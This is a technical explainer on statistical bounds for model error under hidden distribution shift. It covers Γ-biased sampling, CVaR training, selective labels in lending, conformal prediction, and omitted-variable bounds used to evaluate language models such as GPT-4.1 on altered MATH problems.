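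This calculation treats all messages alike. When the error rate varies with x, the bound applies at each input first, and the analyst then averages over the target's inputs:

worst-case target error = E_Q[ min{ Γe(X), 1 − (1 − e(X))/Γ } ].

Applying the formula to each input and then averaging can give a much tighter bound than applying it to the overall error rate. Suppose that a model never errs on half of the inputs and errs 60% of the time on each input in the other half, that the target has the same mix, and that Γ = 3. Applying the formula to the overall error rate of 30% gives a bound of 77%. Applying it to each input gives 0% for the first half and 87% for the second, which average to 43%. The 77% bound is valid but looser than necessary, because it allows for errors on inputs where the source contains none.

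Every test case that an annotator wrongly marks as an error also inflates the bound. At a low error rate and Γ = 3, one percentage point of such mistakes adds three points to the worst case. Sahoo and colleagues contrast their approach with methods for corrupted data, which give cases with large losses less influence so that a few bad records don't ruin the result. Protecting against biased sampling requires giving those cases more influence, because they may represent a much larger share of the target. They conclude that an algorithm cannot simply be "robust", because protecting against one problem can make it more vulnerable to the other.

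### Training a model against the worst case

The formula bounds the error of a model that already exists. Sahoo and colleagues mainly aim to train a model whose worst case is as small as possible, using a quantity from finance called conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. The CVaR at level η is the average loss among the worst 1 − η of cases, so at η = 0.75 it is the average loss among the worst quarter.

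The worst-case weights give every case at least 1/Γ and add something extra for the worst 1/(Γ + 1). The worst-case loss at x is therefore a mixture of the ordinary average and the CVaR:

(1/Γ) · E_P[ℓ | x] + (1 − 1/Γ) · CVaR_η(ℓ | x), with η = Γ/(Γ + 1).

For the advice model with Γ = 3, the ordinary average error rate is 10%. All the errors fall in the worst quarter of cases, where the error rate is 40%. The worst-case error rate is one third of 10% plus two thirds of 40%, which is 30%, as before.

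Computing a CVaR directly means finding the cut-off at every x, which is hard when no two cases have exactly the same x. In 2000, R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed that the cut-off can be found by minimization. Sahoo and colleagues build this into a loss function with one extra argument, a, that plays the part of the cut-off:

ℓ_RU = (1/Γ) · ℓ + (1 − 1/Γ) · a + (Γ − 1/Γ) · max(ℓ − a, 0).

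Raising a makes the second term larger and the third smaller. The best cut-off is where the two effects balance, which happens when 1/(Γ + 1) of the losses lie above a. In practice, one neural network predicts the outcome, another predicts the cut-off α(x), and ordinary gradient descent trains both on source data. If ℓ is convex in the prediction, the new loss is jointly convex in the prediction and a. The error rate isn't convex, so a classifier would need a smoother substitute during training.

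An evaluator can use the same loss with a fixed model and train only the cut-off. The correct cut-off gives the smallest average loss, so apart from sampling error, a badly trained one can only make the estimated worst case too high.

The worst case separates into one problem for each x, so a sufficiently flexible model can solve them all at once. The solution doesn't depend on how common each x is in the target, so the analyst can train the model without the target's inputs, though those inputs must be of kinds that occur in the source. The method also needs little extra data in principle. Sahoo and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, its error shrinks at the best possible rate for ordinary flexible regression, up to a logarithmic factor.

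### Why the limit is on Y given X

Limiting hidden changes separately from recorded ones can give a tighter bound than the simpler approach of limiting the density ratio of X and Y together, because recorded changes can account for most of the ratio that a joint limit must allow. In the example of short and long messages, long ones are 2.5 times as common in the target as in the source. If hidden causes might also double the errors at each length, a joint limit must allow a ratio of 5, and the worst case is five times the source error of 7.2%, or 36%. An analyst who first reweights the messages by length, which gives an error of 12%, and then applies Γ = 2 at each length gets a worst case of 24%.

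A joint limit can also misdirect the caution during training. Sahoo and colleagues illustrate this with two groups. Three quarters of the source cases are in group 1, where the outcome is 10 or −10, and the rest are in group 0, where it is 4 or −4. The positive outcome occurs two thirds of the time in both groups. A model that minimizes the average squared error predicts a third of the positive value, about 3.3 for group 1 and 1.3 for group 0.

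With a limit on Y given X, both predictions move towards zero as Γ grows and reach it at Γ = 1.5, where the negative outcome could be as common as the positive one and zero is the safest guess. With a limit on the joint distribution, the prediction for group 1 falls to 1.0 at Γ = 1.5, but the prediction for group 0 stays at 1.3 however large Γ becomes. The largest losses are all in group 1, so the worst-case distribution puts the entire permitted shift there. This leaves group 0 with no protection against a hidden shift, even though its outcomes are just as uncertain relative to their size.

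In a second simulation, training with the joint limit gives little protection against hidden selection. For inputs above 6, the outcome is close to 10 or −10 with equal probability, and no recorded feature helps to predict which. For inputs up to 6, the outcomes form two bands, determined by a hidden variable U, and only 20% of the source cases are in the U = 1 band. Training with the conditional limit moves the predictions towards this rarer band. Training with the joint limit leaves them almost unchanged, because its worst case contains more inputs above 6, where a different prediction would not help. As Sahoo and colleagues note, the joint limit makes the analyst more pessimistic about the total loss but gives no useful guidance on what to predict.

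### What robustness costs and gains

An earlier version of the paper gives exact figures for a simulation in which 20% of the training cases have U = 1. The outcome again falls into two bands, and the share with U = 1 changes at test time. The table shows the mean squared error of an ordinary model, two robust models, and an "oracle" trained on data from the target.

| Share with U = 1 in the target | Ordinary | Robust, Γ = 2 | Robust, Γ = 8 | Oracle |
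|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 | 10.1 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| 20% (no shift) | 10.5 | 11.8 | 14.1 | 10.5 |
| 50% | 20.9 | 17.0 | 15.9 | 15.7 |
| 90% | 34.9 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 6.3 |

When U = 1 rises to 90%, the group with U = 0 shrinks from 80% to 10%, so covering this shift requires Γ = 8. The robust model with Γ = 8 then has about half the ordinary model's error but almost three times the oracle's. It predicts a value between the bands because it has no information about which will become more common. If U = 1 becomes rarer instead, the robust model has nearly twice the ordinary model's error.

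In the same version of the paper, Sahoo and colleagues also test the method on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. The task is to predict how many days a patient stays, up to ten, from measurements in the first 24 hours. The training set has 7,045 patients and the test set has 7,829. To create a target, they imagine that a patient who stays y days enters the data with probability 1/y, so long stays are more common in the target than in the records. They estimate the target error by counting each test patient y times.

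With Γ = 3, the mean squared error in the target fell from 6.93 to 6.06, while the error without a shift rose from 3.23 to 3.44. The typical error therefore fell by about four hours in the target and rose by about an hour and a half without a shift. This trade is favourable, but the researchers chose a shift that depends directly on the outcome, which is what the method guards against. The size of the shift also suits Γ = 3. For patients whose stays average three days, the limit covers every stay from one day to nine. The 2026 version reverses the design by biasing the training data, resampling patients according to their length of stay, and keeping the original patients as the target.

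The 2026 version adds a naturally occurring shift between two surveys. The source is the 2021 Household Pulse Survey, an online US Census Bureau survey with a response rate of 2% to 10%, and the target is the 2021 Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a telephone survey. The researchers train models on 403,636 online respondents to predict an anxiety and depression score from 44 personal and state-level features, then test them on 423,807 telephone respondents. People who answer an online survey may well differ in mental health from people of the same age, income and education who ignore it.

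This design also tests what happens when the model is too simple to treat each input separately. A linear model has to trade accuracy on some inputs for accuracy on others, and the best trade-off depends on how common each input is in the target. The researchers therefore train both linear models and neural networks, with and without weights for age, gender, education, income and ethnicity.

But the two surveys measure mental health differently. The telephone survey asks about the past 30 days and does not normally produce the score that the models predict. Sahoo and colleagues convert one measure to the other using respondents from Guam, Oregon, Tennessee and Ohio, who answered both sets of questions in 2018. Any difference between the surveys therefore includes both the conversion error and the effect of who chose to respond, and Γ has to cover both.

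### Scores tested only on people whom someone selected

Sometimes past decisions literally select which outcomes are observed. A bank learns whether an applicant defaults only if the applicant got a loan, and a court learns whether a defendant misses a hearing only if a judge released them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A credit score's accuracy among borrowers may be a poor guide to its accuracy among all applicants, because loan officers and applicants knew things that are not in the file.

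Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, limit the difference in outcomes instead of the selection. Let m(x) be the default rate among funded applicants with record x, and n(x) the share of such applicants who did not get a loan. If the default rate among the unfunded lies between m(x) and Γ · m(x), then the rate among all applicants lies between

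m(x) and m(x) · [1 + n(x)(Γ − 1)].

Suppose 2% of funded applicants default, two thirds of applicants have no loan, and Γ = 2. The overall default rate is then between 2% and 3.3%. Γ-biased sampling with the same Γ would allow a rate of up to 4%. The first limit is lower because outcomes are known for a third of these applicants, whereas a new population may have no known outcomes.

Rambachan and colleagues prefer this kind of limit because it is hard to tell how much an unrecorded fact influenced a judge, or a chain of decisions by a bank and then an applicant. A lender may find it easier to say that rejected applicants are at most twice as likely to default as accepted ones with the same file. This choice doesn't rule out using Tan's or Rosenbaum's model, since Rambachan and colleagues show that each implies limits of this form.

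Some measures are harder to bound because the unknown outcomes affect both the numerator and the denominator of a fraction. One is the true positive rate, the share of defaulters whom the score flags as risky. Suppose a score flags 300 applicants and passes 600, and a third of each group gets loans. Among those with loans, 4% of the flagged applicants and 1% of the passed applicants default. If the unfunded applicants default at the same rates, there are 12 defaulters among the flagged and 6 among the passed, so the true positive rate is 67%. Doubling the default rate for all unfunded applicants leaves it at 67%, because both groups of defaulters grow in proportion. In the worst case, the default rate doubles only for the unfunded applicants whom the score passed, and the true positive rate is 12 out of 22, or 55%. In the best case, the default rate doubles only for the unfunded applicants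 whom the score flagged, and the true positive rate is 20 out of 26, or 77%. Rambachan and colleagues show how to find such extremes for real data with linear programming.

They apply the method to 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third of the applications led to loans, and 2.0% of these loans defaulted within five months. If no hidden factor mattered, a benchmark credit score would have an AUC of 0.637. Under a modest limit on hidden factors, where unfunded applicants could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default as similar funded ones, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.575, which is barely better than guessing, to 0.705, which is moderately useful.

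A comparison between income groups was less sensitive to hidden selection. Among funded applications, the score's squared error was 24.2% larger for people below the median income than for those above it. The ranges for the two groups did not overlap until Γ reached 1.69, so hidden selection could explain the gap only if it were at least that strong.

Assumptions about hidden selection can also change who gets a loan. Rambachan and colleagues retrained the score to predict the upper limit on each applicant's default risk at Γ = 2. If the bank funded the safest third of applications under each score, the decisions would differ on 10.1% of all applications.

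### Prediction sets that survive a hidden shift

Conformal prediction gives each prediction a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, whereas an average error rate gives no range for a single case. In the simplest version, an analyst sorts the model's errors on 1,000 held-out cases by size and finds the value that about 900 of them stay below. An interval extending that far on either side of a new prediction then contains the true outcome about 90% of the time, whatever the model. The guarantee depends on the new case coming from the same population as the held-out ones.

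If the density ratio is at most Γ, the analyst can widen the interval in advance to allow for the shift. At Γ = 2, the target can at most double the frequency of any case, so it can at most double the rate of misses. An interval that misses 5% of source cases will then miss no more than 10% of target cases. To keep target misses to 10%, an analyst with 1,000 source errors therefore sets the width at the value that 950 of them stay below. When Γ is large, the width depends on very few errors. At Γ = 20, the source miss rate has to be 0.5%, so the width depends on about the five largest errors out of 1,000.

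Jin, Ren and Candès (2023) develop this idea in full in *Sensitivity analysis of individual treatment effects*. They let a case's density ratio lie anywhere between a lower limit ℓ(x) and an upper limit u(x), which can both vary with the recorded input. A large but known change in X then adds little to the worst-case error rate, because it moves both limits together, and only the gap between them reflects hidden selection. *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) presents an equivalent procedure, developed independently.

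Jin and colleagues apply the method to the outcome each person would have had under the other treatment. The coverage guarantee is exact if the analyst knows each person's probability of treatment given X, and approximate if the analyst has to estimate it. The guarantee holds on average over people, so coverage can be lower for some kinds of people and higher for others. A second version gives a guarantee for the particular dataset in hand, and that guarantee holds with a probability the analyst chooses.

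Jin and colleagues define a person's Γ-value as the smallest Γ at which the interval for the treatment effect includes zero. They computed 90% intervals for students in a programme meant to change their mindset about learning. 20% of the students had Γ-values above 1.05, 7.2% had values above 2, and a few had values as high as 5. Jin and colleagues call this strong evidence that the programme helped some students.

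The guarantee alone supports a weaker conclusion. If hidden confounding is no stronger than 2, at most 10% of all students can have a Γ-value above 2 without having benefited. Only 7.2% of students have such values, so all of them could be false alarms. If confounding is no stronger than 1.05, at most half of the 20% of students with Γ-values above 1.05 can be false alarms. Jin and colleagues recognize that conclusions about a selected group of students require combining the evidence across them, which a guarantee for one randomly drawn student does not do.

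## How are such bounds computed for language models?

Loan files and patient records have fields, such as income or age, that an analyst can enter directly into a statistical model. Text doesn't, so analysts use a numerical representation h(X), and any information this drops counts as part of U. Lin and colleagues use the omitted variable bounds that Chernozhukov and colleagues derived for causal effects to put an upper limit on how much this missing information can raise a language model's average loss in the target.

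### Short and long models

Lin and colleagues fit two models to the representation. The first, g_s, predicts the loss (how badly f does on a case) from the representation alone. The second, α_s, is the density ratio of the representation:

g_s = E_P[ℓ | h(X)], α_s = Q(h(X)) / P(h(X)).

These are the "short" models, a name that econometricians use for regressions with variables missing. Each has a "long" counterpart that uses the whole text and anything relevant outside it, such as who wrote it:

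g = E_P[ℓ | X, U], α = Q(X, U) / P(X, U).

Nobody can fit the long models without U. The short models give this estimate of the target loss:

L_short = E_Q[g_s] + E_P[α_s · (ℓ − g_s)].

The first term is the average predicted loss on the target texts. The second corrects the predictions using source cases, where the true losses are known. Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust because it is correct if either g_s or α_s is correct.

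In the earlier example of short and long messages, with error rates of 4% and 20%, suppose g_s wrongly predicts 10% for every message. The first term is then 10%. The true error rate is 6 points below the prediction for short messages and 10 points above it for long ones. After reweighting, each kind counts for half, so the second term adds 2 points. The total is 12%, the same as importance weighting gave.

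This robustness covers errors in fitting the two short models, but not differences between source and target that h(X) does not capture.

### Deriving the bound

Among source cases with the same representation, the long predictions average out to the short ones: the average of g is g_s, and the average of α is α_s. The true target loss is E_P[α · g], and the short estimate equals E_P[α_s · g_s]. Subtracting one from the other leaves

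L_target − L_short = E_P[(g − g_s)(α − α_s)],

because the remaining terms average to zero. The bias is therefore the average product of two errors, one in predicting the loss and one in predicting how common a case will be. If U affects the loss but is equally common in both populations at each h(X), the second error is zero and there is no bias. There is also none if U becomes more common but has no effect on the loss.

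By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average product of two quantities cannot be larger in size than the product of their root mean squares:

|L_target − L_short| ≤ √E_P[(g − g_s)²] · √E_P[(α − α_s)²].

Both roots involve long models, so the analyst cannot compute them. But each equals a quantity that the data supply multiplied by one that they do not. The first root is C_Y · σ and the second is C_D · ν. Multiplying by ρ, the correlation between the two errors, turns the inequality into an equation:

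L_target − L_short = ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

| Factor | Definition | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ² | E_P[(ℓ − g_s)²] | How far the losses are from the short model's predictions | Data |
| ν² | E_P[α_s²] | How different the two populations look in the representation (1 if they look identical) | Data |
| C_Y² | E_P[(g − g_s)²] / σ² | The share of the leftover variation in loss that U explains, from 0 to 1 | Assumption |
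| C_D² | (E_P[α²] − ν²) / ν² | The proportional rise in the mean squared density ratio when U is added, from 0 upwards | Assumption |
| ρ | Correlation of g − g_s and α − α_s | Whether the cases that become unexpectedly common also have unexpectedly high losses | Assumption |

Lin and colleagues call σ² fidelity and ν² overlap. The names can mislead, since a larger σ² means worse predictions and a larger ν² means less overlap. Unlike C_Y², C_D² is not a share, and it has no upper limit. A C_D² of 0.5 means that U accounts for one third of the long density ratio's mean square.

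Suppose that σ = 0.30, ν² = 1.2 and ρ = 1. This σ is what an analyst would get for a yes-or-no error that occurs 10% of the time and that the representation does not help to predict. If C_Y² and C_D² are both 0.1, the bound adds

√0.1 × √0.1 × 0.30 × √1.2 = 0.033

to the estimated loss. If both are 0.5, it adds 0.164. An estimated error rate of 10% then has a worst case of 13.3% under the weaker assumption and 26.4% under the stronger one.

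### The advice model in these terms

The model that advises patients who may be taking a medicine they don't mention is a useful check, because we know every quantity that involves the unobserved variable. The messages look the same in both populations, so ν² = 1. The true density ratio is 3 for patients on the medicine and 0.5 for the others, which gives a mean square of 2, so C_D² = 1. The overall error rate is 10%, so the standard deviation of the errors is 0.30. The difference between the error rates of 30% for patients on the medicine and 5% for the others explains one ninth of the variance in errors, so C_Y = 1/3. With a single yes-or-no variable, leaving it out causes perfectly correlated errors in the predicted error rate and the density ratio, so ρ = 1. The bias is 1 × 1/3 × 1 × 0.30 × 1 = 0.10, which equals the rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%.

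An analyst who could guess only how much use of the medicine might change would have to set C_Y to its maximum of 1. The worst case would then be 40%, compared with 30% under Γ-biased sampling with Γ = 3. The limit on averages is looser here because it lets errors become four times as common as long as the mean square stays at 2, whereas Γ = 3 caps every ratio at 3.

As with the invented patients, the formula can give impossible values for a yes-or-no outcome. With C_Y = 1, the worst-case error rate reaches 100% at C_D² = 9 and keeps rising as C_D² increases. Lin and colleagues nevertheless write that the bound equals the worst case over all permitted targets. Chernozhukov and colleagues limit this claim to cases where the data impose no further constraints.

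### Two errors in the published formula

The bound in the 2026 paper needs two changes before it is implemented. The first is to the definition of ρ. Lin and colleagues define ρ as the squared correlation between the two errors, and then multiply the bound by it. The derivation above requires the correlation itself, which Chernozhukov and colleagues use. The mix-up may come from the 2022 version of their paper, which defines ρ² as the squared correlation and bounds the squared bias.

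The difference disappears when ρ = 1, but a literal reading makes the bound too low at any smaller value. If the correlation, C_Y² and C_D² are all 0.5 in the numerical example, the actual bias is 0.082, but squaring the correlation gives an allowance of only 0.041.

The second detail is which objective the allowance for U is added to. It should be L_short, but the 2026 paper adds it to the long objective, which already equals the true target loss. Nobody can compute the long objective without U, and anyone who could compute it would not need an allowance. Chernozhukov and colleagues centre their interval on the short estimate, as does the 2026 team in its earlier work on text.

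### The choice of representation

*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) shows why σ and ν are hard to reduce together. It studies how one attribute of a text, such as internet slang, affects readers when the rest of the text stays the same on average. The estimate requires a representation of the rest of the text. A richer representation predicts readers' responses better, which lowers σ², but it also makes it easier to predict whether a text contains slang. If some combinations of words hardly ever occur without slang, the few slang-free texts that contain them get enormous weights, and ν² rises.

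To weigh the two against each other, they use a robustness value:

RV = |estimated effect| / (σν).

The robustness value is the smallest product C_Y · C_D that could bring the effect to zero when ρ = 1. In one test, researchers generated artificial "helpful" votes for Amazon reviews from ten categories of words, so they knew the true effect of each category. They then estimated the effect of one category while giving the estimator between two and nine of the others. With more categories, the estimates generally came closer to the truth and the robustness value rose, even though overlap became worse.

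The extra detail did not always help. When the votes depended non-linearly on the categories, the robustness value for slang was steady up to six categories, then fell sharply just as the estimate began to move away from the true effect. Adding the last category also made ν² jump, because the nine categories together predicted the presence of slang too well.

Another test of the method used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, with a clinical trial supplying the true difference between the drugs. MPNet, a language model that turns sentences into long lists of numbers, had a far larger ν² than any other representation. Compressing its lists to 200 numbers improved the overlap and moved the estimate inside the trial's confidence interval. This is weak evidence about which representation is best, because every representation's 95% interval included both the trial's result and zero.

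*Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models* (2024) studies the part of the gender pay gap that workers' careers do not explain. It shows that a large pre-trained model can predict wages well and still give a biased estimate of this gap if its representation drops variables related to both wages and gender. The paper therefore proposes fine-tuning the model to reduce this bias as well as to predict wages. Similarly, a representation used to bound a shift has to keep whatever is related to both the loss and the difference between source and target.

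### GPT-4.1 on altered mathematics problems

The main evaluation in the 2026 paper uses MATH, a set of problems from American high school competitions, as the source. The targets are two sets of altered problems from *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Twelve doctoral students made small edits to 279 problems from the hardest of MATH's five levels, producing two new versions of each. The "simple" version, which often has different numbers, can be solved by the same method as the original, but the "hard" version cannot.

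For example, one original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten are sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a set order, and the second must be sitting next to both the first and the third. This changes the answer to 1/36, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. GPT-4o solved 67.0% of the original problems, 62.0% of the simple versions and 39.4% of the hard versions.

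Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, which newer models have long since overtaken, so their results are evidence about the method, not about what current models can do. They fitted the short models with six representations: two lexicons that sort words into categories (LIWC and Empath), three older language models (BERT, RoBERTa and MiniLM), and GPT-4.1 itself. They also had the correct answers for the target problems, so they could compare each estimate with GPT-4.1's actual performance.

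The doubly robust estimate, which makes no allowance for U, was too optimistic for both targets, though less so for the simple versions. Lin and colleagues then raised the assumed product ρ · C_Y · C_D until the bound reached the true performance. They did the same with the bound's confidence interval, which gave a range of strengths for each representation.

All six representations had similar ranges for the simple versions, but the strengths were much larger and differed more for the hard versions. GPT-4.1's representation had the narrowest range and the lowest upper end. Lin and colleagues conclude that it captured more of what distinguishes the hard problems from the originals, and they propose using such comparisons to tell whether a model has learned a concept.

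### What the matched strength measures

The matching procedure amounts to one division. The bound meets the true performance when

ρ · C_Y · C_D = (true target loss − L_short) / (σν).

Computing the numerator requires target labels, so the procedure can measure a hidden shift only after the fact. An evaluator who has enough target labels to match the bound can also average the target losses directly. The result for the hard problems would help with a new set of problems only if there were a reason to expect a similar hidden shift there.

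Lin and colleagues describe the matched values as an empirical upper bound on the sensitivity parameters. Apart from sampling error, the division gives the exact product of all three parameters. But because ρ cannot exceed 1, it gives only a lower limit on C_Y · C_D, the explanatory power of U. A much stronger U whose two errors were weakly correlated would produce the same gap.

Dividing the gap by σν complicates comparisons between representations. If the true loss is 0.10 above the estimate and σ = 0.30, the matched strength is 0.33 when ν² = 1 and 0.17 when ν² = 4. The second representation looks half as vulnerable to omitted variables, although its estimate is just as wrong. This matters for the comparison on the hard problems, because Lin and colleagues attribute GPT-4.1's low strength largely to its much larger ν². Comparing the gaps before dividing by σν would give better evidence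 that one representation had lost less of the relevant information.

GPT-4.1's larger ν² may also come from its familiarity with MATH. Lin and colleagues expect that it had seen MATH in training but not the altered problems, so its representation might separate the two sets by familiarity rather than by their logic. Results for GPT-4o suggest that familiarity matters. After a simple alteration, its accuracy fell from 68.9% to 61.0% on problems from MATH's training portion, but only from 64.3% to 63.5% on those from the test portion. The two groups had just 164 and 115 problems, so chance could account for much of the difference.

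Difficulty is another possible explanation. The altered problems all come from MATH's hardest level, but Lin and colleagues describe their source only as MATH. If the source includes easier levels, part of the apparent hidden shift is a change in difficulty, even for the simple versions. MATH records each problem's level, so an analyst could remove this part by comparing the altered problems only with originals from the hardest level.

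### When overlap looks better than it is

Most of the other representations barely distinguished the hard problems from the originals, so their ν² was close to 1, which falsely suggested almost perfect overlap. Huang and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, to search 279 originals for the one closest to each hard problem. The matching original nearly always ranked first. Two problems that need different methods can therefore have very similar representations.

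In the advice model, ν² is 1 when the form omits the medicine. Including it would raise ν² to 2 and lower C_D² from 1 to 0, so the estimate would be 20%, with no bias left to bound. A low ν² therefore makes the bound tighter for any given C_Y and C_D, but it can also indicate that C_D should be larger. Lin and colleagues treat a small ν² as desirable in their 2025 paper, while in their 2026 paper they interpret GPT-4.1's large ν² as a sign that the model detected a real difference. Both interpretations can be right, and ν² alone is not enough to determine which applies.

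Empath had the opposite problem. Its estimated ν² for the hard problems was large and negative, which is impossible for an average of squares. The reason lies in the estimator, which Chernozhukov and colleagues designed to be less sensitive to mistakes in the fitted density ratio. For a shift between two populations it becomes

2 × (average of α_s in the target) − (average of α_s² in the source).

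With the correct ratio, both averages and the estimate equal ν². But if the fitted ratio averages 2 in the target, and a few extreme values raise its mean square in the source to 9, the estimate is 4 − 9 = −5.

In the 2025 paper, several representations had small negative values of ν², which Lin and colleagues attribute to noise. They say that a large negative value, like Empath's on the hard problems, can indicate a severe overlap violation. It could also come from a poorly fitted ratio, since 279 target problems are few for this task. The bound uses ν, which is not a real number when ν² is negative. Lin and colleagues still report a strength for Empath, with a very wide range, but that range has no clear interpretation.

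A sensible ν² is evidence of overlap only in the representation, but the bound also needs overlap in U. If GPT-4.1 trained on every MATH problem and none of the altered ones, then whether it had seen a problem before is a hidden variable with no overlap. The long density ratio is then infinite, so C_D is also infinite and the bound is useless. The matching procedure would still return an ordinary finite number, with no sign that the overlap assumption had failed.

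### Training against the bound

Lin and colleagues also use the bound to train models by choosing the f with the smallest worst case. They define this worst case using the largest values of C_Y and ρ that any candidate model would have, because both can change with f.

With a general loss, the analyst would have to refit g_s whenever f changed, because g_s predicts the loss of f. Lin and colleagues avoid this for squared error and for the usual losses in classification and text generation. In all of these, the label affects training only through its product with the model's raw output. This allows g_s to predict the label, which does not depend on f, while the model's output moves into the other factor:

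α_s = [Q(h(X)) / P(h(X))] × output of f.

The 2026 paper leaves out the square when it defines ν² for this version, but the derivation requires it. The allowance for U now grows with the size of the model's outputs, so minimizing the bound pulls the outputs towards zero. Regularization, a standard way to stop a model from fitting noise, has much the same effect.

In each training experiment, f was a linear model whose inputs were scores for categories of words, and small neural networks estimated g_s and α_s. The results therefore concern language data but do not show what would happen if someone trained a large language model this way.

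The first experiment used Amazon reviews, with musical instruments as the source and office products as the target. Lin and colleagues generated an artificial label from the ten LIWC categories that best predicted helpful votes. They then removed a random selection of these categories before training, and repeated this 100 times. Because they knew which variables were missing, they could calculate the true C_Y, C_D and ρ and use them in the bound. The stronger the missing variables were, the more the robust model outperformed one trained on the doubly robust objective alone. This confirms that the method helps in its best case, when the sensitivity parameters are correct.

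In the other two experiments, nobody knew the true parameters. EmoBank is a set of sentences that readers scored on a five-point scale from negative to positive. The writers had meant the source sentences to be positive and the target sentences to be negative. The model had to predict the readers' scores without knowing the writers' intentions. The Hate Speech data are comments that annotators labelled as hateful or not. The source comments came from Reddit and the target comments came from the social network Gab.

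Lin and colleagues trained models with 11 values of ρ · C_Y · C_D for each dataset. At zero, the method is the same as ordinary doubly robust training. As the value rose, performance on the target improved and then declined, peaking near 0.8 for EmoBank and near 0.06 for Hate Speech. They infer that the omitted variables are strong in EmoBank and weak in Hate Speech. The inference about Hate Speech is plausible because the Reddit comments came from communities chosen for their similarity to Gab's users.

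The EmoBank result is harder to interpret because the researchers split the data on the hidden variable. If the source has only positive intentions and the target only negative ones, their values of U do not overlap, and no finite C_D describes the shift. The bound therefore guarantees nothing, and the experiment can show only that some extra caution helped in this case.

Shrinking the predictions towards zero may explain part of that gain. Readers' scores were presumably lower in the target, since they are correlated with what the writers intended. If Lin and colleagues kept the scores positive, any method that shrank the predictions would have moved them in the right direction, whether or not it modelled a hidden variable. Their two baselines were doubly robust training and training with no adjustment. A third, with ordinary regularization, would show how much of the gain comes from the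 bound.

The two best values also differ by a factor of 13, and Lin and colleagues found them by measuring performance on labelled target data. Without those labels, a user would have to choose the value in advance. Lin and colleagues suggest estimating a plausible value by treating a richer representation as the long model, as they did with MPNet to set the range for these two datasets. Too large a value can make the trained model worse than one with no allowance for U. The best value for EmoBank, 0.8, is far above the point at which performance on Hate Speech began to fall.

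## How large a hidden shift should one assume?

Without labelled target data, an analyst must choose the sensitivity parameter using other evidence, such as how far hidden variables have moved outcomes in other settings or how strongly the recorded variables affect outcomes in the data at hand.

### How large hidden shifts have been

Reddy and colleagues conclude from their experiments that hidden confounding is prevalent in the real-world tables that researchers use as benchmarks. They set out to explain a result from an earlier study of 16 such datasets, in which models that used every available variable predicted better, in both familiar and new environments, than models restricted to causes of the outcome. This is odd if the datasets record all the relevant causes, because non-causal links should be the first to break in a new environment. Their explanation is that the extra variables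 carry information about hidden confounders. The evidence is indirect, since the extra variables would also help if the list of causes left out some that were recorded. But models restricted to a longer list, which added "arguably causal" variables, also predicted worse than models that used every variable.

One measure of conditional shift is I(Y; E | X), the information that the environment E gives about the outcome Y to someone who already knows X. It is zero under pure covariate shift. But it is hard to turn into a bound, and it can be small even when the change is serious. The advice model's error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, yet the measure is only 0.014 bits out of a possible 1, if Y records whether the advice was wrong and a case is equally likely to come from either population.

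Parallel experiments at several sites give more direct evidence. *Beyond reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2025) cites an analysis of welfare-to-work programmes in which changes in recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites. Reweighting one site's participants to resemble another's would therefore have removed very little of the gap.

Percentages like this depend on how the analyst splits the gap. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky devised a split for drops in model performance, which Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, adapt to survey answers. It compares outcomes on a shared distribution of inputs, proportional to

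P(x)Q(x) / [P(x) + Q(x)],

which favours inputs that are reasonably common in both populations. Suppose that long messages again rise from 20% to 50% of the total, and that a hidden change also doubles the error rates, from 4% to 8% for short messages and from 20% to 40% for long ones. The shared distribution has 32% long messages, and the error rate moves in three steps:

| Inputs | Outcomes | Error rate |
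|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 7.2% |
| Shared | Source | 9.1% |
| Shared | Target | 18.1% |
| Target | Target | 24.0% |

The middle step, the conditional part, accounts for 54% of the rise. An analyst who reweights straight to the target's inputs gets 12% before the outcomes change and 24% after, so the conditional part accounts for 71% of the rise. Both shares are correct. They differ because the hidden change hurts performance most on long messages, which are more common in the target than in the shared distribution. Both calculations need outcomes from the target, so they can describe only shifts that have already happened.

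### Reporting the tipping point

An analyst can put off choosing Γ by working out how large it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. For a treatment effect, this is the Γ at which the range first includes zero. The conclusion about an AI system is more likely to be that its error rate stays below some limit τ. Solving the worst-case formula under Γ-biased sampling for Γ gives the tipping point for a source error rate e:

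Γ* = max{ τ/e, (1 − e)/(1 − τ) }.

If a hospital will accept an error rate of up to 15%, the advice model, which has a 10% error rate, has a tipping point of 1.5. A model with a 1% error rate would have a tipping point of 15. When error rates differ between inputs, the analyst applies the worst-case formula to each input and raises Γ until the average worst-case error rate crosses the limit.

Allowing for sampling error lowers these figures. With 1,000 test cases, an observed rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate of nearly 12%, which lowers the tipping point to about 1.26. The hospital also has to set its limit before seeing the results, because raising the limit from 15% to 20% moves the tipping point from 1.5 to 2 without any change in the model.

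A tipping point of 1.5 means that the conclusion holds if errors become at most 1.5 times as common at the same recorded input. Someone still has to judge whether a larger change is likely. McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, observe that researchers often treat a large value as reassuring, although it is hard to have any intuition about its absolute size. A hospital that found 1.5 reassuring would have been wrong, because the advice model's errors doubled in the target.

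### Using a recorded variable as a yardstick

Benchmarking, also called calibration, uses a recorded variable to judge how large a shift a hidden one might cause. The analyst treats the recorded variable as if it were missing and measures how much difference this makes.

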